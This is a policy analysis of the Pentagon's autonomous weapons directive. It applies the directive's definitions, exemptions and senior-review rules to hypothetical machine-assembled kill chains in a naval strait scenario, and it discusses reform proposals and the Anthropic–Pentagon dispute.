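This route may become more common. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing internal documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous when software designates the target and an operator approves it, because the definition does not require the operator to find the target or to spend any minimum time on the decision.

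### Does setting an area, a period and a target type count as selection?

A defender of the broader orders could reply that the major already selected the targets by deciding that tank landing ships between the headlands should be sunk before 4 a.m. On this view, the drone only finds the ships that fit that description, and it makes no more of a choice than a missile that homes in on a hull.

The directive's text partly supports this reply. Its definition of target selection does not require anyone to see, count or name each target. A specific target group is a discrete group of "potential targets", which suggests an operator can select a group before confirming every member. People also routinely identify particular things by description. For example, "the ships that left the harbor at midnight" clearly picks out a particular flotilla.

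The directive's clause on homing missiles also helps the major's case. A missile that locks on after launch responds to whatever suitable target its seeker finds, so its users rely on tactics to put the right ship in front of it. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous, even though they control what it hits largely by choosing the place, time and type of target. The major could claim to be doing the same over a larger stretch of water.

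The principles that Work proposes in the CNAS paper concern human judgment, and they do not make a weapon semi-autonomous. He writes that once a person starts a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, a weapon may finish it alone within authorized limits, including limits of space and time. In his view, people have exercised appropriate judgment if the weapon's selection and engagement of the target are tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Work applies the same principles to the decision to activate an autonomous weapon, so he can hold the major responsible for the attack and still say that the drone selected the ship.

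The text provides stronger evidence against the reply, starting with the glossary's exclusion of types of target. A defender might answer that the exclusion covers only a type with no other limits, such as every tank landing ship in the enemy's navy, and that adding an area and a deadline makes the group specific. But the directive expects autonomous weapons to have such limits too. Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) requires testing and training to give enough confidence that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will complete engagements within a period and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Scharre notes that the limit on area was new in 2023 and concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

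The paragraphs on senior review follow the same pattern. Before formal development, the reviewers must check that an autonomous weapon is designed to stay within a suitable period and area (4.1.c(2)). They also consider its "target selection and engagement logic" (4.1.c(3)), which makes sense only if the weapon itself does some selecting. Paragraph 1.2.c(2) refers to the "intended target sets" of autonomous weapons that have already passed review. So people set the period, area and kinds of target even for weapons the directive calls autonomous. If setting those limits counted as selecting the targets, almost every autonomous weapon that met the policy would become semi-autonomous, and the reviewers would have very little to review.

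Older weapons support the same conclusion. Before the 2023 revision, Gregory Allen used the Harpy drone as an example in a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Harpy searches only a given region, for at most nine hours, and only for radars that match an onboard library, yet its manufacturer acknowledges that it is an autonomous weapon. Allen stresses that the Pentagon's threshold depends only on the ability to select and engage targets, so software that helps a weapon fly or navigate does not affect its category.

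Work also classifies two American weapons as autonomous because they would choose their targets after a person activated them, even though both had limits on where they could search and what they could attack. A ship fired the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile toward an enemy vessel's estimated position, and if the missile found nothing there, it searched the area that the vessel could have reached since launch. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could search a box of 62 square miles for missile launchers and other targets in its library. The Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

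The comparison with homing missiles also fails. The clause assumes that an operator has already selected certain ships and that the tactics then help the missile find only those ships. Under the order for any tank landing ship, the operator may not have selected particular ships when the drone takes off, so the drone's own search determines which ships become targets.

The reply is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it can be right when the major uses an area, a period and a type to point at one known group. A ninth tank landing ship arriving from another port at 3 a.m. would show the difference. If the major's order described only the eight ships from the harbor, the drone may not attack the ninth until someone selects it. If the drone may attack the ninth as well, the major has described a type of target and left the drone to select the ships. The directive does not set out this test,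 but it follows from the requirement that the group be "discrete" and from the glossary's repeated use of "particular", which Just Security also reads as a sign that very broad categories do not qualify. A drone that recognizes ships only by type could not tell the ninth from the other eight. To keep the attack to the ships the major selected, it would need reliable tracks from the cameras or a person to check the target before the drone dived.

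## Is a kill chain assembled by software a weapon system under the directive?

The directive covers only weapon systems, so this question comes before any question about who selected the target. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and "systems that are not weapon systems". If the major's control system is excluded, the directive does not require anyone to test it, train people to use it or submit it to senior officials for review, even if it decides which missile goes to which ship.

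The directive's flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review starts with a proposed autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system and has no step for determining whether something is a weapon system. Paragraph 2.2.b calls for acquisition rules that make programs document why a weapon is exempt from review. Scharre compares this to a box that programs have to check, which should keep weapons from escaping review. But an office that buys planning software has no reason to document an exemption unless it already suspects that it is buying part of a weapon. The working group that supports the senior reviewers can advise on whether a given weapon system needs approval (5.1.c), but only when a military service or another part of the department asks.

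### What the directive leaves out

In the strait, the camera drones and the relay boat are unarmed, so the directive does not cover them by themselves. The two boats that jam the escorts' radars are harder to classify. The directive covers both kinetic and non-kinetic force, and paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. That exemption would be pointless if a jammer could never be a weapon, so a jamming boat may be a weapon system even though it fires nothing.

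The cyberspace exclusion makes more sense if it covers tools for attacking or defending computer networks. The control system is software running on a network, but when it sends a missile toward a landing ship, its purpose is to sink the ship. If the exclusion covered any system that depends on software, it would cover almost every modern guided weapon, yet the directive requires programs to test a weapon's software and protect it from cyberattack.

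The remaining exclusion, for systems that are not weapon systems, depends on what a weapon system is. The directive's glossary does not define the term and refers readers to the department's dictionary. The *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines a weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons" together with "all related equipment, materials, services, personnel" and any means of delivery and deployment needed for "self-sufficiency".

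The wording may have changed since 2021. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* lists a December 2025 edition, and the full dictionary is on a site that requires a military access card, according to their *DoD Terminology Program* page. The definition seems to have been stable before 2021, since *Weapons System*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, reproduces it from an older edition.

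A launcher with its truck, missiles and crew clearly fits the dictionary definition. "All related equipment" could also include the camera drone that found the ship and the software that passed on its position, but only if the launcher needs them for self-sufficiency. A launcher without its own radar needs to get the ship's position from elsewhere, but if any of six camera drones could supply it, the launcher does not need any particular drone. It is also unclear from the dictionary whether self-sufficiency covers information about targets or only fuel, spare parts and trained people.

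The definition was probably never meant to decide such cases. It comes from the military's publication on joint operations, and the dictionary's introduction warns that terms written for employing forces "may not be optimal for policy developers". The dictionary counts personnel as part of a weapon system, but the directive distinguishes a weapon system from the operator who might intervene. Applied literally, the dictionary definition would make a launcher crew part of the weapon system they are supposed to control.

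The directive's text leaves room for at least three readings. All three are inferences from the text, not official positions.

### Judging each armed unit alone

On the simplest reading, each launcher and each armed drone is a separate weapon system, so the control system is a decision-support system and falls outside the directive.

Much of the directive's text suggests that a kill chain assembled by software is not itself a weapon system. The statement of purpose refers to "armed platforms", and Scharre notes that the word "armed", added in 2023, clarifies that the policy does not cover unarmed surveillance drones. The exclusion would mean little if a camera drone came under the directive whenever it passed a position to a missile. Senior officials review a weapon at formal development and at fielding, which are also stages in the life of a product that the department buys. The Congressional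 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role, so software does not become a weapon by being sophisticated.

A problem arises when the major lets a launcher fire automatically at whatever position the control system sends. The launcher is not an autonomous weapon by itself, because it did not select the ship. It is not clearly semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the ship, and software cannot be an operator. The software that selected it is not a weapon on this reading. A chain containing no autonomous weapon could therefore find, select and sink a ship that no person had selected. That is hard to reconcile with a policy meant to reduce unintended engagements.

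Paragraph 2.12.c partly closes this gap. Without specific approval, combatant commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions from senior review. If the launcher was exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon, connecting it to software that picks its targets would arguably break that rule. But the rule would help only if someone noticed that the new data link had changed what kind of weapon the launcher was.

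### Treating the assembled chain as one weapon

The dictionary's phrase "a combination of one or more weapons" does not require the parts to be in one place or to come from one program. Its entry for an unmanned aircraft system lists the network needed to control the aircraft as a component. A missile, the drone that found its target and the software that joined them could therefore make up one weapon system, at least while they work together.

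The department already treats a Patriot air and missile defense battery as one weapon system, although its radar, control station and several launchers are on separate vehicles. Scharre uses Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as examples of weapon systems with several modes of operation, some more autonomous than others. It would make little sense to ask whether a Patriot launcher is autonomous by itself, because it depends on the radar and control station for its targets.

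An April 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes an accident in the 2003 Iraq war that illustrates why the combination matters. After a Patriot unit shot down an allied Tornado jet, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The change set off an automatic engagement, and the battery shot down another friendly aircraft. The danger came from how the launcher, the control software and the crew's orders worked together, so inspecting the launcher alone would not have revealed it.

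Paragraph 1.2.d(2) of the directive also refers to dispersed defenses. It exempts certain supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases and crewed platforms, including "networked defense" in which the weapon system is not at the base it protects. According to Scharre, the 2012 policy required such weapons to be near people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned.

This language supports the whole-chain reading less than it first appears to. The distance it mentions is between the weapon system and the base, not between a sensor and a launcher. It shows that the department expects weapons to defend distant places through a network, but not that everything on the network is part of the weapon. The Patriot precedent is also limited, because engineers designed the radar and launchers to work together and the Army trains crews on the combination. A mosaic chain might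 connect a Navy boat to a Marine launcher for twenty minutes, with crews who have never met. Patriot shows that separate vehicles can form one weapon system, but a brief connection between units may not be enough to do so.

The whole-chain reading also sets no obvious limit on what counts as part of the weapon. If the camera drone is part of it, the relay boat that carried the drone's signal might be too, and so might the satellite that gave the drone its position. Other military rules depend on knowing where one weapon system ends. For example, the dictionary describes a weapon engagement zone in air defense as airspace in which responsibility for attacking threats normally rests with "a particular weapon system". If everything that contributed to a shot were one system, responsibility for a zone would be much harder to assign.

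### Asking whether the software can trigger a weapon

A middle course is to classify the control system by what its output leads to. The software is a decision-support system if it shows three ships to the major and waits, but it is part of the weapon if its output fires a launcher or sends an armed drone to attack without further human action.

This trigger test uses the same logic as the directive's categories, which depend on whether a person must still choose the target before the attack. It also preserves the exclusions, because a program that only recommends plans stays outside the directive. Once a launcher fires on the program's output alone, the program is equipment the launcher needs to work, which fits the dictionary's self-sufficiency requirement much better.

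The human has to act after the target is identified. If at 1:30 a.m. the major approved a plan that named no ships, and at 2:30 the software identified one and fired, the approval would not keep the software outside the directive.

The test's main weakness is that it comes from the definitions of autonomy, and neither paragraph 1.1.b nor the dictionary uses it to decide what a weapon system is. It also gives great weight to a human act that may involve little thought. The control system would fall outside the directive if a Marine pressed a button two seconds after a dot appeared on a map, even though the software had done nearly everything else.

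The same software could also move in and out of the directive's scope during one night, as the major turned automatic firing on and off. Paragraph 1.2.c suggests a solution, because for review purposes it treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon. By analogy, a control system would fall under the directive if it had any mode in which its output could trigger a weapon, whether or not the major used that mode.

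The table applies the three readings to three ways of attacking a landing ship.

| Arrangement | Each armed unit alone | The whole chain | The trigger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Marine at the launcher selects the ship from a drone's picture and fires | The launcher is semi-autonomous. The control system is outside the directive | The chain is one semi-autonomous weapon system | Same result as judging each unit alone |
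| The control system identifies the ship and the launcher fires automatically | The launcher fits neither category clearly. The control system is outside | The chain is an autonomous weapon system | The launcher and control system together are an autonomous weapon system |
| An armed drone searches for any landing ship and attacks it | The drone is autonomous. The control system is outside | The chain is an autonomous weapon system | The drone is autonomous. The control system counts only if it can send the drone without a person's approval |

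The trigger test fits the directive best. It gives the automatic launcher a category, which judging each unit alone does not, and it avoids treating every relay and satellite as part of a weapon. But a program office could use the directive's text to defend judging each armed unit alone, and it would have an incentive to do so, since its planning software would then need no weapons review.

### Who operates the chain?

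In the strait, one Marine might fly a camera drone while three others run a launcher and the major approves the plan. The drone pilot and the launcher crew meet the directive's definition of an operator because each of them operates a platform or weapon system, but nobody operates the whole chain.

For target selection this may not matter. A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets selected by "an operator", and the definition does not require that person to operate the weapon that fires. The Marine with the camera drone operates a platform, so that Marine could select the ship and the launcher crew could fire. Armed forces have long divided the work this way. The dictionary defines a spotter as someone who reports the results of naval gunfire and "may also designate targets" for guns that other people fire.

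The Marine would still have to know that the choice was to attack. If the Marine labels a vessel as a landing ship so that other drones can follow it, and the control system then uses the label to fire a missile, a person has identified the ship but has not selected it as a target. Software that can put any sensor into any kill chain makes this confusion more likely than it was for a spotter, who knew the radio reports were going to a gun crew.

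The directive also sets requirements for operators, which are harder to divide among people who have not worked together. A weapon's interface must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform (1.2.a(3)). The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities (2.9.b(7)). A drone pilot may know nothing about how the missile's seeker tells a ferry from a landing ship. The launcher's crew can meet these requirements alone if the weapon is only the launcher, but if it is the whole chain, the pilot and the crew may need training on the combination, including the software that assembled it.

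Supervision raises a similar problem because it requires someone able to stop an engagement in time. A chain can have several operators and still lack anyone with both the information and the means to intervene. The launcher crew can stop a launch but may not see the ferry enter the area, while the drone pilot can see the ferry but may have no way to stop the missile.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a division of responsibility that could help. Designers set the system's basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors stay in real-time contact with the system and can override or halt it. The engineers could fill the first role and the major the second. The third would be hard to fill in a mosaic force because the force's designers expect jamming to break contact, unless each launcher and armed drone had a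 supervisor close enough to keep a link.

### Should autonomous weapons rules cover targeting software?

Decision-support systems are a possible gap in the directive because they can shape an attack without applying force. ARI calls the Pentagon's Maven software, which helps analysts find targets, a "non-lethal application with lethal implications". Citing news reports, ARI says AI sped up target generation in the 2026 war with Iran and that the same operations produced targeting errors. ARI does not show that the software caused the errors, and it says it remains unclear whether analysts had the capacity to properly assess the recommendations they received.

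A system outside the directive is still subject to other rules. The law of war applies to the people who use it, and the department's AI ethics principles apply to the department's AI capabilities whether or not they are in weapons. But the system does not have to undergo the directive's own checks, which include weapons testing related to unintended engagements and, for some systems, senior review.

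The broadest recent proposal, in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), would apply enhanced oversight to any military system that meets two criteria. First, machine learning must be necessary to the system's function and create risks such as misidentifying targets or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, the system must use that capability, with some degree of autonomy, to make or advise on decisions about lethal force, "with or without human oversight". The paper's examples of existing systems include armed drones, as well as Maven and other command software.

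The major's control system would probably qualify if it used machine learning to choose kill chains, even if a Marine approved every shot. This would close the gap that the trigger test leaves when human approval is only a formality. But under the first criterion, a control system built from hand-written rules could escape the extra oversight even if it made the same recommendation about the same ship and was just as much a part of the attack. The directive avoids this problem because its categories don't depend on the type of software.

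Annett and Giordano would describe autonomy function by function. They object to calling a whole system autonomous when only some of its functions are, and they want a statement of which functions are autonomous, what their limits are and how people will apply those limits in practice. Software that sorts sensor data could have more freedom, while target designation and engagement would need immediate human evaluation and approval. This approach suits a mosaic force because no one has to decide first which components make up the weapon. It would also be much stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous engagement. They call the directive's scope insufficient and recommend revising the directive every two to three years and agreeing on a common vocabulary.

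ARI proposes that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document listing known failures and appropriate uses. This rule could cover the control system without anyone having to decide whether it is a weapon. ARI also wants a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defense and a waiver for commanders. The delay would stop some automatic launches, but it would do little about a misleading recommendation, since five seconds may not be enough for a launcher crew to find out that the dot on their map is a ferry. ARI describes the delay as a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it.

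Just Security prefers to clarify the existing definitions. Its example is "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for systems that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions while proposing courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such systems fit in the directive's categories, and Just Security wants this specified in the update that the White House ordered in June 2026. The control system in mosaic warfare raises the same problem, especially if it moves from proposing plans to sending orders.

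Congress could also write a rule about force instead of weapons. Senator Kelly's provision on human authority over lethal force, which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported, takes this approach. Such a rule could apply to a whole kill chain, whatever the legal status of its software. Price reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026) that Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October, while Hegseth pushed to speed up adoption of drones and AI.

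If the Pentagon changes the directive's definitions, it must notify the defense committees within 30 days and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service. It must also report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Targeting software might never appear in those reports if the department does not consider it part of a weapon.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

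In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. ARI describes a contract dispute in which the company wanted to keep safety guardrails and the Pentagon wanted to keep full capabilities. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

The directive does not use the term "fully autonomous weapon," although the Congressional Research Service equates "full autonomy" with the directive's autonomous category. A company and the Pentagon could therefore agree to ban Claude from fully autonomous weapons and still disagree about what the ban forbids, depending on how each reads the directive. News reports cited by ARI placed Claude inside Maven during the operations against Iran. As long as people select the targets, none of the three readings makes that an autonomous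 weapon. If Maven instead sent positions straight to a launcher that fired automatically, Claude would be part of an autonomous weapon under the trigger test, but it would still be decision support if each armed unit counted alone.

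## Which machine-assembled kill chains would need senior review?

Only autonomous weapon systems need senior review, and the directive exempts several kinds of them. In the strait, an armed drone that searches for any landing ship would need review however one defines the weapon system, but a drone that can attack only ships a person has selected would not. Supervised defense and jamming, which would be common jobs in a mosaic force, are mostly exempt when each unit counts as a separate weapon, but some could lose the exemption if the whole kill chain counted as one weapon.

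### Two rounds of approval

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. These approvals are in addition to the ordinary ones for buying a weapon.

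Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing process. Formal development of a smaller program begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it, and does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

Early research therefore needs no senior review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. Even the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental then. The services could spend years connecting prototype drones and launchers in exercises before anyone had to request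 a review. A commander who used the same prototypes in a real operation would be fielding them.

In the first round, the officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within a suitable period and area, accounts for risks to non-targets, and makes failures acceptably rare. They also check that the program has plans for realistic testing, including against enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

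In the second round, senior reviewers check that the program has demonstrated that its interfaces, training and tactics allow appropriate human judgment. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their legal review. For the major's armed drones, the first round might examine how the software is supposed to tell a landing ship from a ferry, and the second might examine how often it succeeded in trials with jamming and real ferries.

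Under the first-round criteria, the officials must consider human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon" (4.1.c(1)). Scharre notes that this phrase was new in 2023 and takes it to mean that reviewers should consider a weapon in the context of its intended use. In a mosaic force, the planning process would include the control system. Reviewers of an armed drone could therefore ask how the software assigns the drone's tasks and what the major sees before approving a plan, even if the software is not itself a weapon. But they could ask these questions only if some weapon in the chain needed review.

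The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the officials in both rounds. Its members represent the Pentagon's policy, acquisition and research offices, its lawyers, AI office and operational testers, and the Joint Staff. The group helps identify problems with a weapon and advises on how to fix them, but does not decide whether to approve the weapon.

The waiver for urgent military need has become easier to request. The 2012 text joined the three reviewing officials with "and", while the 2023 text joins the four eligible officials with "or", and Scharre concludes that any one of them can now ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver without the others' agreement. The 2012 waiver also did not cover the legal review, but the current clause has no such exception.

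A weapon with a waiver would still have to go through legal review and testing. The waiver covers only Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c of the directive. Paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the services to conduct legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Section 3 requires testing. However, the senior officials would not have to verify that the reviews or the testing had been adequate.

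### The exemptions in 2012 and 2023

Both versions exempt certain weapons because of how the department intends to use them. The table compares the exemptions.

| Type of weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt. On an uncrewed platform, the weapon must not select new targets if communications fail | Exempt if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. No condition about communications |
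| Supervised defense of installations and crewed platforms | Exempt for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not if the weapon selects people as targets | Exempt with the same limits. Now includes networked defense by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt against equipment, with no requirement that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack |
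| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |

Supervised weapons that defend people are now exempt from senior review only for local defense against time-critical attacks, which leave defenders very little time to respond, or saturation attacks, which involve more incoming weapons than defenders can handle one by one. This restriction does not apply to supervised weapons that defend drones, such as an automatic gun protecting an uncrewed boat, though it does apply to a similar gun on a crewed warship. Scharre calls the omission interesting but does not explain it. The omission could matter a great deal in a mosaic force, where many of the units would be uncrewed.

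The 2012 directive could also require senior review of a semi-autonomous weapon that fell outside the exemptions. The 2023 text requires it only for autonomous weapons, including those with semi-autonomous modes. A March 2026 Congressional Research Service summary still lists semi-autonomous systems among those that need senior review, which is broader than the current text.

### Weapons that lose contact

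The 2012 communications condition was a design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, and a weapon that did not meet it needed senior review. Scharre's line-by-line comparison does not cover the condition's removal in 2023.

The result is usually the same without the condition. For example, a drone with a mode for seeking new ships after it loses contact is not exempt, because its engineers intend it to work autonomously in that mode.

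The two versions differ most when no one has decided what the drone should do. Suppose its recognition software keeps running after the link fails, and no one has tested what happens if its assigned ship has already sunk. The 2012 rule required the program to design the drone so that it would not choose another ship. Under the 2023 rule, the program could claim the exemption by truthfully reporting that it intended the drone to attack only ships selected by an operator.

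The directive's general requirements still offer some protection, since a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended must end it or get more input from an operator. The glossary also lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, so a competent test program should test for them. But Scharre notes that the 2012 directive called for measures to "ensure" that weapons met such requirements, while the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence" that they do, which he considers softer.

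Mosaic warfare makes this omission more important because Clark and colleagues expect units to lose contact and want them to keep working without it. An armed drone that turned back whenever its radio failed would be little use to the major. The Congressional Research Service also lists operating where communications are degraded or denied as an expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons. Designers would therefore be under pressure to let the drone continue, and the 2012 condition limited what it could do without senior approval.

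Restoring the condition would restrict a mosaic force fairly little. A drone could still finish its attack on a ship the major had selected before the link failed. The department could also build drones that found new targets during an outage, as long as the senior officials approved them. The condition would mainly affect programs that would otherwise develop this ability without a review.

### Six cases in the strait

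The directive's flowchart has four questions, and a yes to any of them sends a weapon through ordinary acquisition procedures instead of senior review:

- Does a previous senior approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends crewed platforms or installations from time-critical or saturation attacks on them, by attacking equipment?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking equipment?
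- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment?

If every answer is no, the weapon needs review. If the officials refuse approval, the department may not develop or field it. The following table assumes none of the weapons has a previous approval or a waiver. Its results are inferences from the Department of Defense's 2023 text, not official rulings.

| Case | Result if each unit is a separate weapon | Deciding words | If the whole chain is one weapon system |
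|---|---|---|---|
| An armed drone attacks one named ship | No review if the drone has no autonomous mode | "without any modes of operation" (1.2.d(1)) | Review if any part of the chain gives it a non-exempt autonomous mode |
| An armed drone searches an area for any landing ship | Review | "can select and engage targets" (glossary) | Review |
| A missile battery defends a distant base against a salvo | No review if an operator supervises | "networked defense" (1.2.d(2)(a)) | No review if the chain has no other use that requires it |
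| An armed drone defends an uncrewed boat | No review if an operator supervises | "for defending" (1.2.d(3)) | Review if the chain also searches for ships to attack |
| An uncrewed boat jams a radar | No review | "non-lethal, non-kinetic" (1.2.d(4)) | Probably review if the chain also fires missiles |
| An armed drone loses contact and attacks a new ship | Review if the drone is meant to do this | "intended" (1.2.d(1)) | Review if any software in the chain is meant to choose the new ship |

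The strike on a named ship shows that the review concerns what a weapon can be used for, not only what it does in a particular attack. The major has selected the ship, so the attack is semi-autonomous. But if the drone also has a mode for finding its own targets, it needs senior review even if the major never uses that mode. A service could avoid the review by buying a simpler drone without that mode, but it would lose the exemption if it later added the mode through a software update.

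If the whole chain is one weapon system, the control system's abilities also help determine whether the chain needs senior review. A chain whose software can send a target directly to a launcher has an autonomous mode, even if a person selects every target in a given operation. On that reading, a very flexible control system could bring many otherwise exempt weapons into senior review.

The search for any landing ship is the clearest case for review because the drone selects the ship, the attack is lethal, and neither defensive exemption fits. Those exemptions cover the defense of particular installations, platforms and vehicles, not of a coastline in general, so they would not apply even if the major argued that sinking an invasion fleet is defensive.

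The need for review is less clear if a camera drone finds the landing ship and the control system orders a launcher to fire automatically. The chain needs review if it counts as one weapon. It also needs review under the trigger test, which counts software as part of a weapon if its output can cause an attack without further human action. If each armed unit counts as a separate weapon, a program office might never request a review. Both versions of the attack could sink the same ship with the same amount of human involvement, but only the armed drone would certainly have gone through senior review.

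Suppose the enemy fires forty missiles at an air base behind the beach. An air defense battery twelve miles away has the range to hit them but cannot detect them, so the control system connects it to a radar boat. The battery fires automatically while a sergeant at the base supervises it over the network. The 2023 text exempts this arrangement from senior review. Scharre reads the 2012 exemption as requiring people to be at the same place as the weapon, and on that reading the arrangement would have needed review.

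The exemption becomes doubtful if the sergeant loses contact. Breaking Defense concluded that the battery would still be allowed to fire with no one on site and a remote operator who could neither see the situation nor give orders. Firing could save the base if the enemy jammed the network just before attacking, but it could also kill a friendly aircrew if the battery malfunctioned.

The glossary gives some reason to question that conclusion. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed to let operators stop an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and jamming is one of the listed causes of failure. If no one can stop the battery once jamming begins, it arguably isn't operator-supervised and the exemption does not apply. The program office could answer that the definition concerns the weapon's design and does not require every radio link to survive. It could also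 avoid the argument by putting a crew member beside the battery, or by making the battery stop firing when the link fails, though the second option would cost the base its defense during an attack.

The armed escort for an uncrewed boat raises the separate problem of what counts as "defending." If an enemy patrol craft approaches the relay boat, an escort drone may select and attack it without senior review, as long as an operator can intervene. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near a tank formation, it could fight the tanks, provided it did not target people.

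The exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people, but Breaking Defense pointed out that enemy tanks usually have crews inside. Scharre counts aircraft and vehicles as materiel, so the patrol craft would presumably qualify despite its crew, though a sailor in the water would not.

In the strait, the major could send the relay boat into the convoy's path and let its escort attack any landing ship that came close. The result might be much the same as ordering the drone to hunt for landing ships, which requires review. The directive is better read as treating this use of the boat as bait for an ambush, not as defense, because the exemption depends on the intended use. Combatant commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Still, the text sets no maximum distance from the boat and doesn't require the enemy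 to attack first, so the major could argue that the exemption applies.

The simpler case is jamming by the boat alone. It may find an escort's radar and jam it without an operator selecting that radar, and it is exempt from senior review because jamming is non-lethal and non-kinetic. An anti-radar missile would not be exempt. The 2012 glossary included such missiles in its definition of electronic attack, but the exemption covered only "some forms" of it and required the force to be non-kinetic.

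The result could change if the jamming boat and a missile launcher counted as one weapon system. Suppose a Marine selects the landing ship as the launcher's target, while the boat selects the radar by itself. Considered separately, the launcher is exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon and the boat is exempt as a jammer. No exemption clearly fits the combined system, because no operator selected the radar and the missiles are lethal. Yet a person selected the only target of lethal force. This is a reason to avoid the whole-chain reading, which would send the attack to senior officials because of the jamming, its least dangerous part.

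In the last case, an armed drone loses contact on its way to a named ship, finds that a missile has already sunk the ship, and attacks another landing ship. If the major had selected all eight ships from the harbor and the drone can tell that this is one of them, the drone is attacking a target the major had already selected and can remain exempt from senior review. If engineers designed the drone to find a replacement target by itself, it needed review before they began formal development. If they did not intend this, the attack is an unintended engagement, and the failure lies in the drone's design, testing or use.

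The new target might instead come from another drone still in radio range. While the major is out of contact, that drone's software could send the armed drone a ship's position and a command to attack. Considered alone, the armed drone has not selected the ship, but no operator has either. Under the whole-chain reading or the trigger test, the two drones and their software form an autonomous weapon that needs review. Clark and colleagues want units to coordinate during outages, so a review of a mosaic force would need to examine which commands the units can send each other.

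Across the six cases, the exemptions cover defense and jamming fairly broadly, but offensive searches still need senior review. This division is reasonable for weapons with fixed jobs. It works less well when the control system can give an escort drone a new job in minutes, because the exemption applies to the drone's intended use and may not cover the new job.

### What is known about actual reviews

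Little public evidence shows how the procedure works in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to the outlet, this could mean either that no program had the characteristics that trigger a review or that any that did had received a waiver.

Confusion about the procedure may also have discouraged programs from trying. Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that some leaders in the department saw the 2012 review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems. A program manager who believed this had a reason to keep an operator selecting the targets, or to leave the weapon in the experimental stage. As of March 2023, Kahn had found no evidence that any weapon had gone through the review.

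By then the Pentagon had become less open. In January 2023, it told groups affiliated with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that it could not comment on specific weapons, according to the campaign's founding coordinator, Mary Wareham. That December, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department had not confirmed whether any system had gone or was going through review. A year later, DefenseScoop (2024) still described officials as "tight-lipped" about the reviews and their outcomes.

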